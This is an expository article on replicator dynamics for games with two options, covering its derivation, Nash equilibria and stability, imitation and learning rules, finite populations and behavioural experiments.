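# Replicator dynamics for a choice between two options

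## The replicator equation for two options

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on how many others already follow it. The field began in biology, where John Maynard Smith and George Price used it in 1973 to explain why animals of one species seldom fight to the death. Economists later applied it to people who choose between roads or technical standards. Half a century on, the replicator equation remains the most widely used equation of the field, as Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, point out. With only two options it fits on one line:

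dp/dt = p(1−p)Δu(p)

The adoption share p is the fraction of the population that chooses the first option. It is also the probability that a random member chooses that option, so p = 0.3 can describe a population in which 30% always choose it or one in which everyone chooses it 30% of the time. The left side, dp/dt, is the rate at which the share changes. The payoff advantage Δu(p) is the expected utility of the first option minus that of the second at the current adoption share.

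Utility is a number that ranks outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. When the outcome is uncertain, expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. Suppose an option has a utility of 5 for someone who meets an adopter of the first option and 1 for someone who meets anyone else. If a quarter of the population are adopters, its expected utility is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2. For animals, the payoffs are fitnesses, meaning reproductive success relative to some baseline (Sandholm, 2009, *Evolutionary Game Theory*). The equation uses only the difference between the two options' expected utilities, so a bonus that both options share cancels out. Doubling every utility makes the population change twice as fast but has no other effect.

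Payoffs need not come from meetings between pairs. In Sandholm's example of a highway network, a commuter's payoff is the negative of the delay on the chosen route, and the delay depends on how many others drive there. The population state is everything the payoffs depend on at a given moment. In the simplest case, it is p alone.

### From growing numbers to a changing share

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, derived the equation from population growth. They imagined individuals who keep one behaviour for life and whose offspring behave as the parent did. Let n₁ be the number of individuals of the first type and n₂ the number of the second, and let them grow at rates r₁ and r₂:

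dn₁/dt = r₁n₁ and dn₂/dt = r₂n₂

The whole population then grows at the average rate r̄ = pr₁ + (1−p)r₂. Since p is n₁ divided by the total, its proportional growth rate is the first type's rate minus the rate of the total, which gives dp/dt = p(r₁ − r̄). Now substitute the average:

r₁ − r̄ = r₁ − pr₁ − (1−p)r₂ = (1−p)(r₁ − r₂)

and so dp/dt = p(1−p)(r₁ − r₂). In the last step Taylor and Jonker let the payoff of a behaviour be the growth rate of its users, which turns r₁ − r₂ into Δu.

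In the factor p(1−p), the p appears because growth is proportional to the number of parents. The 1−p appears because the first type is part of the average it is compared with, so the more common it becomes, the less its growth rate can exceed that average. Suppose the first type has 100 individuals and grows at 3% per unit of time, while the second has 900 and grows at 1%. The formula says the first type's share rises at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0018. A direct count agrees, since after one unit of time there are about 103 and 909 individuals, which gives the first type a share of 10.18%. If the first type instead shrank by 1% and the second by 3%, the first type's share would rise just as fast.

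According to *A Survey of Replicator Equations* (Sigmund, 1984), geneticists had known a version of the replicator equation since the 1930s, and chemists studying the origin of life had arrived at the same form for molecules that copy themselves. Taylor and Jonker brought it into the study of animal behaviour. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named it in 1983, borrowing "replicator" from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who used the word for anything that copies itself and has variants that leave different numbers of copies. Imitation and learning lead to the same equation without births or deaths.

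The derivation makes two assumptions. The first is that the share p changes smoothly. Sigmund (2011) notes in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* that this requires a very large population, unless p stands for an expected value. The second is that the game accounts for the whole difference in growth. Tarnita and Traulsen consider two types that would grow at different rates even if they never interacted, in a population whose growth is limited. The equation for p still contains the factor p(1−p), but the first type's advantage now depends on the total number of individuals as well as on p, so an equation in p alone no longer describes how p changes.

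A difference in basic growth rates can change the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, the second type drives out the first when both have the same basic growth rate. If the first type's basic rate is 1.5 and the second's is 1, the two coexist, with the first making up about 18% of the population. Anyone who applies the equation therefore has to include every source of advantage in Δu and check whether Δu depends only on p.

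### What the factor p(1−p) does

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.1 and to about 0.01 at p = 0.01, and it is zero at p = 0 and p = 1. It is positive everywhere in between, so the direction of change there depends only on the sign of Δu. An interior state, one with both options in use, is therefore stationary, meaning that p no longer changes, exactly when Δu(p) = 0.

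The factor adds stationary states at p = 0 and p = 1, whatever the payoffs. In Taylor and Jonker's setting, these states are stationary because a type with no members has no offspring.

A change of scale makes the factor disappear. The odds of adoption are p/(1−p), the number of adopters per non-adopter, and their natural logarithm is the log-odds. Its derivative with respect to p is 1/p + 1/(1−p), which equals 1/(p(1−p)). Multiply by dp/dt and the factor cancels:

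d/dt ln(p/(1−p)) = Δu

Sigmund states the same fact as a quotient rule, in which the ratio of two shares grows at a rate equal to the difference of their payoffs. This is almost obvious in terms of the growing types, because the odds are n₁/n₂. The endpoints p = 0 and p = 1 are infinitely far away on the log-odds scale, so a population that uses both options can approach either one but never reach it.

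The rule is simplest to apply when the advantage is constant, a case the geneticist R. A. Fisher treated long before evolutionary game theory existed. Suppose Δu = 0.1 and adoption starts at 1%, so the odds are 1 to 99. At 50% adoption the odds are 1 to 1, so the log-odds must rise by ln(99), or about 4.6. At a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, this takes about 46 time units. Going from 50% to 99% takes another 46.

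The same steady climb is an S-shaped curve when plotted as a share. Going from 1% to 2% takes 7 time units, while going from 50% to 51% takes 0.4. The option's advantage is the same throughout, though an observer who saw only the shares might conclude that it had suddenly become more attractive around the middle. An option that starts a hundred times rarer, at 0.01% instead of 1%, takes only twice as long to reach 50%, or 92 time units.

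The factor p(1−p) is also a variance. If we assign 1 to each member who chooses the first option and 0 to everyone else, these numbers have mean p and variance p(1−p). Selection between two options needs both to be present, and p(1−p) measures how evenly mixed they are. The payoffs in the population have variance p(1−p)Δu², because a fraction p earns one amount and the rest earn an amount that differs by Δu.

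That second variance is also a speed. The average payoff in the population is ū = pu₁ + (1−p)u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the expected utilities of the two options. If neither depends on p, then ū changes only because people move from one option to the other, and

dū/dt = Δu × dp/dt = p(1−p)Δu²

If payoffs stay fixed as p changes, the average payoff never falls, because a square cannot be negative. With Δu = 0.1 and the population evenly split, it rises by 0.0025 per unit of time. In most games payoffs change with p, so this result does not show that the replicator equation always leads a population to higher average payoffs.

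### Nash equilibrium and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard counterexample is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, Miękisz (2018) describes two suspects in a bank robbery, each of whom can stay silent (cooperate with the other) or testify (defect). Each gets three years off the sentence if both stay silent, and one year off if both testify. If only one testifies, that suspect gets five years off and the silent one gets no reduction.

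Now let a large population play this game in random pairs, with p the share who cooperate. A cooperator earns 3 against another cooperator and 0 against a defector, so the expected utility of cooperating is 3p. Defecting yields 5p + (1−p) = 1 + 4p. The payoff advantage of cooperating is therefore

Δu(p) = 3p − (1 + 4p) = −(1 + p)

and the replicator equation reads dp/dt = −p(1−p)(1+p). The advantage is negative at every share. Starting from 99% cooperation, the population is down to one half after about 2.5 time units, and the share goes on falling towards zero.

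The average payoff also falls as p falls. It equals 1 + 3p − p², which is 3 when everybody cooperates and 1 when nobody does. At p = 1/2, people moving to the option with the higher payoff raise the average at a rate of 0.56, which is the term p(1−p)Δu² from before. But each new defector also lowers the payoff of everyone who might meet that defector, which reduces the average at a rate of 1.31. The average therefore falls by 0.75 per unit of time, even though each person who switches to defection gains by switching.

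The state p = 1, where everybody cooperates, is stationary because the factor 1−p is zero there. But a lone defector would earn 5 instead of 3, so the population stays at p = 1 only as long as it contains no defectors.

A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a state in which no individual can gain by switching while everyone else stays put. In a large population one person's switch leaves p practically unchanged, so the test needs only the payoff advantage at the current share:

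- if 0 < p < 1, then Δu(p) = 0, because otherwise the users of the worse option would gain by switching;
- if p = 1, then Δu(1) ≥ 0;
- if p = 0, then Δu(0) ≤ 0.

Universal cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, since Δu(1) = −2. Universal defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, since Δu(0) = −1. The definition considers only whether one player could gain by switching alone. If all the defectors switched together, each would gain 2, and such joint switching becomes important in the Stag Hunt.

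Taylor and Jonker use "equilibrium" for any state in which all the options in use do equally well. Universal cooperation qualifies because only one option is in use. Song, Duong and Han (2026), in *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, also call every stationary state an equilibrium. Under either usage, people at an equilibrium may still have a reason to change.

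### The folk theorem for two options

Stationary states and Nash equilibria are different but closely related. Game theorists call the results that connect them the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) lists four parts for any number of options, and *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (Chen, Yi and Ma, 2026) gives essentially the same four. With two options, each part has a short proof that assumes only that Δu is continuous in p.

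Every Nash equilibrium is stationary. If it is an interior state, Δu is zero there, and at either end p(1−p) is zero.

If a population starts with both options in use and p converges to a limit p*, then p* must be a Nash equilibrium. If p* were strictly between 0 and 1 but not a Nash equilibrium, Δu(p*) would be nonzero. By continuity, p would then move in one direction at no less than some minimum speed everywhere near p*, so it would pass through the neighbourhood instead of converging. If p* were 1 but not a Nash equilibrium, Δu(1) would be negative. By continuity, Δu would also be negative just below 1, so p would fall whenever it came close to 1 and could not converge to it. The same argument with the signs reversed covers p* = 0.

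It follows that every stable state is a Nash equilibrium. A stable state is a stationary state to which the population returns after a small disturbance. If the disturbance leaves both options in use, the population returns along an interior path, and the limit of such a path is a Nash equilibrium. The conclusion also holds under Hofbauer and Sigmund's weaker notion of stability, which requires only that the population remain nearby, because an end state that is not a Nash equilibrium repels every population close to it.

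The fourth part concerns strict Nash equilibria, in which anyone who switched alone would do worse. With two options, these can lie only at p = 1, where they require Δu(1) > 0, or at p = 0, where they require Δu(0) < 0, because a lone switcher loses nothing at an interior equilibrium. A strict equilibrium is always stable. For example, if Δu(1) > 0, then Δu is also positive just below p = 1, so p rises back to 1 after a small drop.

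The converse of each of these statements is false. Universal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is stationary but not a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium can also be neither stable nor the limit of any interior path. Suppose the first option has a payoff of 1 against itself and 0 against the second, while the second always has a payoff of 1. Then Δu(p) = p − 1. At p = 1 the advantage is zero, so nobody gains by switching. Below 1 it is negative, so even a single percentage point of the second option starts a decline that ends at p = 0. Finally, a state can be stable without being a strict equilibrium, as happens whenever two options coexist stably.

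With two options, a population that starts with both in use always converges to a Nash equilibrium. The equation allows only one direction of motion at each value of p, so the share p can never turn round. Since p also stays between 0 and 1, it must approach a limit. Convergence is not guaranteed with three options. In the versions of Rock–Scissors–Paper that Hofbauer and Sigmund discuss, the shares can circle the equilibrium indefinitely or spiral away from it.

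### Which states are stable

To test an interior state p*, look at a small deviation d = p − p*. Since Δu(p*) = 0, the payoff advantage near p* is approximately its slope there times d, and the replicator equation becomes

dd/dt ≈ p*(1−p*) × (slope of Δu at p*) × d

A negative slope makes the deviation shrink. If a few too many people adopt the first option, it becomes the worse one and its share falls back. With a positive slope, an accidental increase in the share makes the first option the better one, so the share keeps growing and the state is unstable. The factor p*(1−p*) affects how fast the deviation shrinks or grows, but not which of the two happens. If the slope is exactly zero, stability depends on the sign of Δu on either side.

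Maynard Smith and Price had defined stability without an equation of motion. In Taylor and Jonker's version, a population is in an evolutionarily stable state if any sufficiently small group that adopts a different mixture of behaviours earns less on average than the rest. (Most authors speak of an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, meaning a strategy that resists such invaders once everyone uses it.) With two options, suppose the invading group uses the first with frequency q. Its average payoff exceeds that of the others by (q − p*)Δu, where Δu is evaluated at the population's slightly altered share of the first option. For the invaders always to earn less, Δu must be negative just above p* and positive just below it, which is exactly the condition under which the population returns to p*.

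So with two options, evolutionary stability and dynamic stability coincide, as Taylor and Jonker remark. With more options they can differ, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes the general fit between them as imperfect at best. Taylor and Jonker proved that an evolutionarily stable state is dynamically stable in continuous time, apart from degenerate cases, and then built a game with three options in which a dynamically stable state is not evolutionarily stable. In that game, an invading mixture of two types does better on average than the residents, but one of the two types does much better than the other and outgrows it. As the mixture changes, the population circles the equilibrium and spirals back in. This can't happen with two options, because the population can only move along a line.

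If the payoffs come from random pairwise meetings, Δu is a straight line in p, so its values at p = 0 and p = 1 determine the dynamics. Chen and colleagues count four cases for two options and 49 for three. Two of the four cases differ only in which option wins, which leaves three patterns.

| Δu when nobody adopts | Δu when everybody adopts | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | the second option wins | Prisoner's Dilemma, first option cooperation |
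| positive | positive | the first option wins | Prisoner's Dilemma, first option defection |
| positive | negative | both coexist | the snowdrift game |
| negative | positive | the starting share decides | the repeated gift game |

In Sigmund's version of the snowdrift game, two players receive 40 dollars each if they raise a fee of 30 dollars. If both contribute, they split the fee and keep 25 dollars each. If only one contributes, the contributor keeps 10 dollars and the other player keeps 40. If neither contributes, neither gets anything. When p is the share of contributors and utility is measured in dollars, contributing yields 10 + 15p and not contributing yields 40p, so the advantage of contributing is Δu(p) = 10 − 25p. This is positive below p = 0.4 and negative above it, so a population that starts with both kinds present settles at 40% contributors. Both kinds then earn 16 dollars,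 while each player would earn 25 if everyone contributed.

Sigmund's gift game shows how one feature of a situation can change the pattern. Each of two players may give the other 15 dollars at a personal cost of 5. Played once this is a Prisoner's Dilemma: keeping the money is better by 5 dollars, whatever the other player does. Now let the same pair play m rounds on average, and compare two behaviours only. One is Tit for Tat, which gives in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move, and the other is never giving. Two Tit for Tat players earn 10m each. Against someone who never gives, a Tit for Tat player loses 5 in the first round and nothing after that, while the partner gains 15. Two players who never give earn nothing. With p the share of Tit for Tat,

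Δu(p) = −5 + 10(m−1)p

which is negative at low shares and, once m exceeds 1.5, positive at high ones. The two meet at the threshold p* = 1/(2(m−1)).

Tit for Tat takes over if it starts above the threshold and dies out if it starts below it. This is called bistability, meaning that two states are stable under the same conditions and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. The set of starting points that lead to a stable state is its basin of attraction. With an average of two rounds, the threshold is one half. With ten rounds, it drops to about 5.6%, so nearly every starting point is in Tit for Tat's basin. Even then, a population in which nobody gives is at a stable Nash equilibrium, and a few reciprocators cannot move it away from that state.

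When payoffs do not come from pairwise meetings, Δu can be a curve that crosses zero several times. The slope test then applies to each crossing. If the slope is nonzero at every crossing, stable and unstable states alternate, and each unstable state separates two basins of attraction.

All this assumes that people respond to current payoffs. Miękisz studies populations that respond to past payoffs, in games where the two options coexist. In an imitation model, the mixed state remains stable if the delay is short, but beyond a certain delay the shares start to oscillate around it. That threshold is π/2 divided by the rate at which deviations would shrink without a delay. In the snowdrift game the rate is 0.4 × 0.6 × 25 = 6, so a delay of more than about 0.26 time units destabilises the 40% state. The factor p(1−p) affects the outcome here because it is part of the rate. The way the delay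 arises also matters, since in Miękisz's second model, where new players are the offspring of parents who played in the past, the mixed state is stable for any delay.

### Several groups

Populations are often made up of groups that face different incentives, such as buyers and sellers, or travellers to different destinations. Song and colleagues give each group its own adoption share and its own equation,

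dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(1−pᵢ)Δuᵢ

where Δuᵢ, the payoff advantage for members of group i, may depend on the shares in all the groups. A state is a Nash equilibrium if no member of any group can gain by switching alone. The earlier conditions therefore apply group by group: Δuᵢ = 0 where a group mixes, Δuᵢ ≥ 0 where all its members adopt the first option, and Δuᵢ ≤ 0 where none do.

Averages across groups can mislead. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In the first, everyone adopts and the advantage of adopting is 0.3. In the second, 40% adopt and the advantage is zero. Overall, 70% adopt and the average advantage is 0.15. In a single population, these figures would mean that the remaining 30% would gain by switching. Here, they all belong to the second group and have nothing to gain, so the state is a Nash equilibrium. If the first group's advantage were −0.3, the state would still be stationary,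 but it would not be a Nash equilibrium because every member of that group would be better off with the other option.

Half of the folk theorem still holds with two groups. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour in the Centipede* (2026), a study of a game with two roles, notes that every stable steady state is a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is a steady state. Two groups have four corner states, in which each group is unanimous, and all four are stationary whatever the payoffs. Song and colleagues drew the payoffs independently from a normal distribution and found that each corner is stable with probability 1/4. A corner is stable in such games exactly when a lone switcher in either group would lose. So on average one of the four corners is a Nash equilibrium, and the other three are stationary only because an unused option cannot spread. States in which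 both groups mix exist in about 22% of these random games, and only a quarter of those states are stable.

The factor p(1−p) also matters more when there are several groups. It still cannot reverse the direction in which any one group moves, but each group has its own factor. An evenly split group moves faster than a nearly unanimous one with the same payoff advantage, and this changes the path of the whole population. The factors can also affect stability. For a state in which both of two groups mix, Song and colleagues calculate two eigenvalues, which give the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. Their sum is the slope of each group's payoff advantage with respect to its own share, multiplied by that group's p(1−p) and added up over the two groups. The state can be stable only if this sum is negative. When one slope is positive and the other negative, the sign of the sum can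 depend on the two factors.

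## Copying and learning as sources of the factor p(1-p)

Copying other people and learning by trial and error can each explain why traffic should follow the replicator equation. The explanation based on population growth does not apply, because a commuter who switches roads leaves no offspring.

### Meetings between users of different options

Suppose each member of a large population reconsiders their choice now and then, on average once per unit of time. A member who reconsiders looks at one other member, picked at random, and either copies that member's option or keeps their own.

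Such a meeting can change p only if the two people use different options. The person reconsidering uses the second option with probability 1−p and sees a user of the first with probability p, so a chance to convert to the first option comes up with probability (1−p)p. By the same reasoning, a chance to convert to the second comes up with probability p(1−p). At p = 0.1, each makes up 9% of all meetings, and in the other 82% there is nothing to copy. If c₁ is the probability that people take a chance to convert to the first option, and c₂ the probability that they take a chance to convert to the second, then

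dp/dt = p(1−p)(c₁ − c₂)

The factor p(1−p) comes entirely from who meets whom. Payoffs enter only through c₁ and c₂.

Now suppose that people copy only those who earn more, with a probability of k times the difference in payoffs. When the first option is ahead, c₁ = kΔu and c₂ = 0. When it is behind, c₁ = 0 and c₂ = −kΔu. In both cases c₁ − c₂ = kΔu, so

dp/dt = kp(1−p)Δu

This is the replicator equation with its speed multiplied by k. A probability cannot exceed 1, so k can be at most 1 divided by the largest possible payoff difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 5, k is at most 1/5, and cooperation takes at least a dozen revisions per person to fall from 99% to 50%.

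In *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations*, the physicist Dirk Helbing derives the replicator equation this way, from equations like those Ludwig Boltzmann wrote for colliding gas molecules. The approach goes back to Helbing's work of 1992 and also covers meetings with other effects. *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions* distinguishes imitation from avoidance, where people give up an option on meeting someone who uses it, and from compromise, where a meeting between users of two different options leads to a third. Only a special case of imitation yields the replicator equation. Avoidance involves pairs who use the same option, which make up p² or (1−p)² of all meetings.

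### Why copy in proportion to the difference

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, the economist Karl Schlag (1996) found a reason to prefer proportional copying to the simpler rule of copying anyone who did better. Schlag imagined people who repeatedly choose between options with uncertain payoffs. They know the lowest and highest possible payoffs, they see the option and latest payoff of one other person, and they forget everything from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the odds of each option's payoffs.

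Such a rule has to meet two conditions. First, people may switch only to the option they have just seen, because an unseen one might be the worst. Second, when users of two options look at each other, the difference between their chances of switching must be proportional to the difference between their payoffs. The second condition is needed because people see single payoffs but want to move towards the higher expected payoff. If their chances of switching differ by k times the payoff difference in every meeting, they also differ on average by k times the expected payoff difference, a proportionality that a nonlinear rule does not guarantee.

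Schlag showed that copying anyone who did better can spread the worse option. For example, if a safe option always pays 3, and a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, the gamble has the higher expected payoff, 4. But its users get nothing 60% of the time, and then a neighbour who chose the safe option has done better. The table gives the chance of switching when users of the two options meet.

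| Rule | From safe to gamble | From gamble to safe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy anyone who did better | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| copy in proportion to the other's lead | 0.28 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| copy in proportion to one's own shortfall from 10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| copy in proportion to the other's payoff | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 |

Under the first rule, everyone in a large population ends up playing safe. The other three rules all lead to the replicator equation with k = 1/10, even though two of them use only one of the two payoffs. Schlag still preferred copying in proportion to how much better the other person did. Among the rules that raise expected payoffs as fast as possible, this is the only one under which nobody ever copies a person who did worse, and it involves the least switching.

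### The Fermi rule

Many simulations use a different rule, which takes its name from a function in statistical physics. Under the Fermi rule, the probability of copying a peer is

1/(1 + e^(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff)))

The number β measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. The probability of copying a peer follows an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 when the peer is far behind, one half when the payoffs are equal, and close to 1 when the peer is far ahead. With β = 1, people copy a peer who is one unit ahead 73% of the time and one who is one unit behind 27% of the time.

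Suppose first that people compare the average payoffs of the two options, perhaps because everyone has played many rounds. Then c₁ − c₂ works out as tanh(βΔu/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as its argument. The equation becomes

dp/dt = p(1−p)tanh(βΔu/2)

The direction of change still depends only on the sign of Δu, so the stationary states, their stability and their basins of attraction are unchanged. Only the speed differs. It is β/2 times that of the replicator equation when the advantage is small, and it levels off when the advantage is large because people cannot copy more often than they reconsider. Rising from 1% to 50% therefore takes at least 4.6 revisions per person, however good the option is.

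Hofbauer and Sigmund extend the folk theorem to every smooth copying process in which options with higher payoffs grow faster. With three or more options, though, the shape of the copying rule can affect which options survive. If the rule is almost any nonlinear function of the payoff difference, there are some games in which an option can survive even though it always earns less than another.

### Payoffs from a single encounter

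People often know only how their latest encounter went. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) analyses a model in which every member plays one game with a random opponent. A member who reconsiders then compares the payoff from that game with the payoff of a peer, who has probably played against somebody else. A large population again follows the replicator equation if the probability of copying is proportional to how much more the peer earned, but not if it depends nonlinearly on the difference, as under the Fermi rule.

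The safe option and the gamble show why. A gambler is 7 ahead of a safe player 40% of the time and 3 behind 60% of the time, which makes an average lead of 1. On the Fermi curve a lead of 7 counts for hardly more than a lead of 3. With β = 1, the two give values of 0.998 and 0.905 for the difference in copying chances, so on average

c₁ − c₂ = 0.4 × 0.998 − 0.6 × 0.905 = −0.14

and the gamble declines. If people compared average payoffs instead, the figure would be tanh(0.5), or +0.46.

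In a game where both options coexist, a nonlinear rule can also move the stationary state. Take the snowdrift game, where the replicator equation leads to 40% contributors. A contributor earns 25 or 10 dollars, depending on the partner. Now let people copy anyone with a higher single payoff, a rule for which the textbook chapter *Mean Dynamics* gives the general formula. A non-contributor who has just met a contributor has 40 dollars and beats every contributor, and this happens with probability p. A non-contributor who has met another has nothing and loses to every contributor, which happens with probability 1−p. Hence

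dp/dt = p(1−p)((1−p) − p) = p(1−p)(1−2p)

and the population settles at 50%. There, contributors earn 17.50 dollars on average and the others 20, so any contributor would gain by switching. The state is stable without being a Nash equilibrium, so the folk theorem fails for this rule. The Fermi rule with β = 0.1 per dollar lies in between, at about 45%. The ends p = 0 and p = 1 remain stationary under all these rules, since nobody there can see a different option.

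### One person who learns from rewards

The same factor can arise when a person learns without observing anyone else. In 1973 the economist John Cross adapted a rule from psychologists' models of learning. In this rule, a person chooses the first option with probability p and receives payoffs between 0 and 1. After each choice, the probability of repeating it moves toward 1 by a fraction of the remaining distance. That fraction is the payoff times a step size s.

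The learner picks the first option with probability p, and p then rises by su₁(1−p). The learner picks the second with probability 1−p. The probability of the second option then rises by su₂p, so p falls by the same amount. The expected change in p is

p × su₁(1−p) − (1−p) × su₂p = sp(1−p)(u₁ − u₂)

With p = 0.3, payoffs of 0.8 and 0.5, and s = 0.1, p rises by 0.056 after 30% of choices and falls by 0.015 after the other 70%. On average it rises by 0.0063.

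In learning, p appears because an option can bring a reward only if the learner tries it, and 1−p is how much further the probability of choosing that option can rise. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997) that if the learning steps are small enough, the learner's path stays close to the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time.

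The two differ in the long run. Each choice of the second option shrinks p by a fixed percentage, so after a run of such choices the learner may never try the first again. With steps of constant size, the learner almost surely settles permanently on one option, which can be the worse one.

It also matters whether p describes one person or a whole population. If everyone chooses the first option 30% of the time, everyone learns, but if 30% of people always choose it and the rest never do, each person's p(1−p) is zero and nobody learns. Among people who learn this way and face the same payoffs, the average p changes more slowly than the replicator equation predicts, and the shortfall grows with the variation in p between people.

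### Best responses

Copying requires someone to copy, and reinforcement requires trying the option. Someone who can work out what the other option would yield needs neither. If such people switch with a probability of k times the gain, the share p choosing the first option changes at the rate k(1−p)Δu when that option is better and kpΔu when it is worse. Each rate keeps only one of the two terms in p(1−p), the share of people who still have a reason to switch.

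Best-response adjustment goes one step further: whoever reconsiders always takes the better option. This gives

dp/dt = 1−p if Δu > 0, and dp/dt = −p if Δu < 0

An option that nobody uses can now appear. In the snowdrift game, a population with no contributors reaches 40% contributors after about half a revision per person and stays there, whereas under the replicator equation it would remain at zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, universal cooperation is no longer stationary, because the first person to reconsider defects. An option with a constant advantage rises from 1% to 50% after 0.7 revisions per person.

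Hofbauer and Sigmund note that, with two options, best-response dynamics otherwise lead to the same outcomes as the replicator equation, including the same basins of attraction in a bistable game. But to choose a best response, people have to know the current population state and the payoff of an option that perhaps nobody uses, whereas to copy they only have to observe one other person.

### Exploration

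People who copy can also bring back an unused option if they sometimes choose at random. Suppose that a person who reconsiders picks one of the two options by a coin toss with probability μ, and otherwise copies in proportion to the payoff difference. *Mean Dynamics* gives the general formula, which for two options becomes

dp/dt = (1−μ)kp(1−p)Δu + μ(1/2 − p)

At p = 0 the rate is μ/2 and at p = 1 it is −μ/2, so neither end is stationary any more. (In *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates*, explorers always switch to the other option, which doubles the second term.)

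A little exploration keeps even a losing option in use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with k = 1/5 and μ = 2%, the population settles at 4.6% cooperators, where copying removes cooperators as fast as random choices add them.

More exploration can leave a population with one stable state instead of two. In the gift game with exactly two rounds, the threshold for Tit for Tat is 50%. Payoffs run from −5 to 20, so k is at most 1/25. With k at 1/25 and 5% exploration, the two stable states move inwards to 16% and 84%. They approach each other as μ grows and merge at 50% when μ reaches 1/11, about 9%. Beyond that point, the population goes to an even split from any start.

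### Chance in a finite population

The equations so far describe very large populations. In a population of 100, chance affects who meets whom, and p changes in steps of one percentage point. Traulsen and Hauert (2009) analyse finite populations like this in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. Without exploration, a population that reaches p = 0 or p = 1 stays there. If people sometimes copy the option that does worse on average, as they do under the Fermi rule or when they compare single encounters, a chance run of copying can take the population from any other state to either of these two. Such a run eventually happens, so one option always disappears.

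If both options have the same payoff, an option's share does not change on average and eventually reaches 0 or 1, so the probability that it reaches 1 equals its starting share. An option with one adopter among 100 people therefore takes over with probability 1%.

A payoff advantage shifts these odds. Under the Fermi rule with average payoffs, the next change in the number of adopters is e^(βΔu) times as likely to be a gain as a loss. The factor p(1−p) cancels because it is the same for gains and losses. For a constant advantage with βΔu = 0.1, Traulsen and Hauert's formula gives an option with one adopter among 100 people a 9.5% chance of taking over, so it usually fails even though it is better. With ten adopters, the chance is 63%. With a disadvantage of the same size, an option with one adopter has a chance of about one in 200,000.

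In a bistable game, a new option starts below the threshold and can cross it only by chance. When payoffs influence copying only weakly, an option with a single adopter in a large population of N people has a better chance of taking over than the neutral 1/N if its threshold is below one third. Tit for Tat meets this condition in the gift game when the game lasts more than 2.5 rounds on average. The one-third arises because invaders meet their own kind about a third of the time over the course of an invasion. If rare exploration keeps supplying new adopters, a bistable population moves back and forth between the two ends, spending more time at the one with the larger basin of attraction.

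Where both options coexist, one must still vanish eventually, but the average wait grows exponentially with population size, so this matters little in practice. Random fluctuations in the share also shrink as the population grows. If two equally good options start evenly split, one revision per person typically moves the share by about 5 percentage points among 100 people and half a point among 10,000.

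Helbing warns that the average over many populations can also be misleading. If a hundred populations start at the threshold of a bistable game, about half end up on each side, so their average share stays near the middle even though hardly any populations are there.

### How people revise their choices in experiments

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010), 400 biology students played a Prisoner's Dilemma for money in groups of 16 over 25 rounds. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each, and two defectors earned 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 40 cents and the cooperator nothing. Each student had four neighbours on a virtual grid, made one choice per round for all four games, and then saw what the neighbours had chosen and earned. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the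 other 10. Cooperation started at about 70% with both fixed and changing neighbours, then declined in much the same way.

In the groups with fixed neighbours, the students made 5,760 decisions to keep or change their choice. At first, 62% of these matched the rule of always copying the best earner in the neighbourhood. The share that didn't match, initially 38%, shrank by about 4% per round. A random choice would match the rule half of the time, so Traulsen and colleagues modelled the early rounds as 76% random choice and 24% copying.

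Exploration was easiest to see when all four neighbours had made the same choice as the student, because pure copying would then produce no switches. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation in 25% of 1,400 cases. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection in 28% of cases, though there were only 45 of these. If half of all random choices repeat the old option, these figures correspond to a μ of at least 50%, far more than many models assume.

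Students also switched to a neighbour's choice more often the more that neighbour had earned. A Fermi curve with β = 1.20 per euro fitted the data, giving a 77% chance of copying a neighbour who had earned one euro more. At the same payoff difference, defectors were less likely to switch than cooperators.

These patterns do not prove that the students copied anyone. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and found that about 75% of choices matched the best neighbour's previous choice. But the best neighbour was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, appeared to be copying. When they reshuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times, so that matches could not come from copying, they got almost as many. The real neighbourhoods produced slightly more matches, and the difference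 was statistically significant. In an earlier experiment on a larger grid, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, more than 70% of actions looked like imitation, but the excess over chance was not significant.

A rival explanation, which researchers call moody conditional cooperation, does not involve payoffs. The more of their neighbours had cooperated, the more likely students were to cooperate again if they had just cooperated, and the less likely they were to cooperate if they had just defected. This explanation fits the same data because a student with more defecting neighbours usually sees larger payoff differences.

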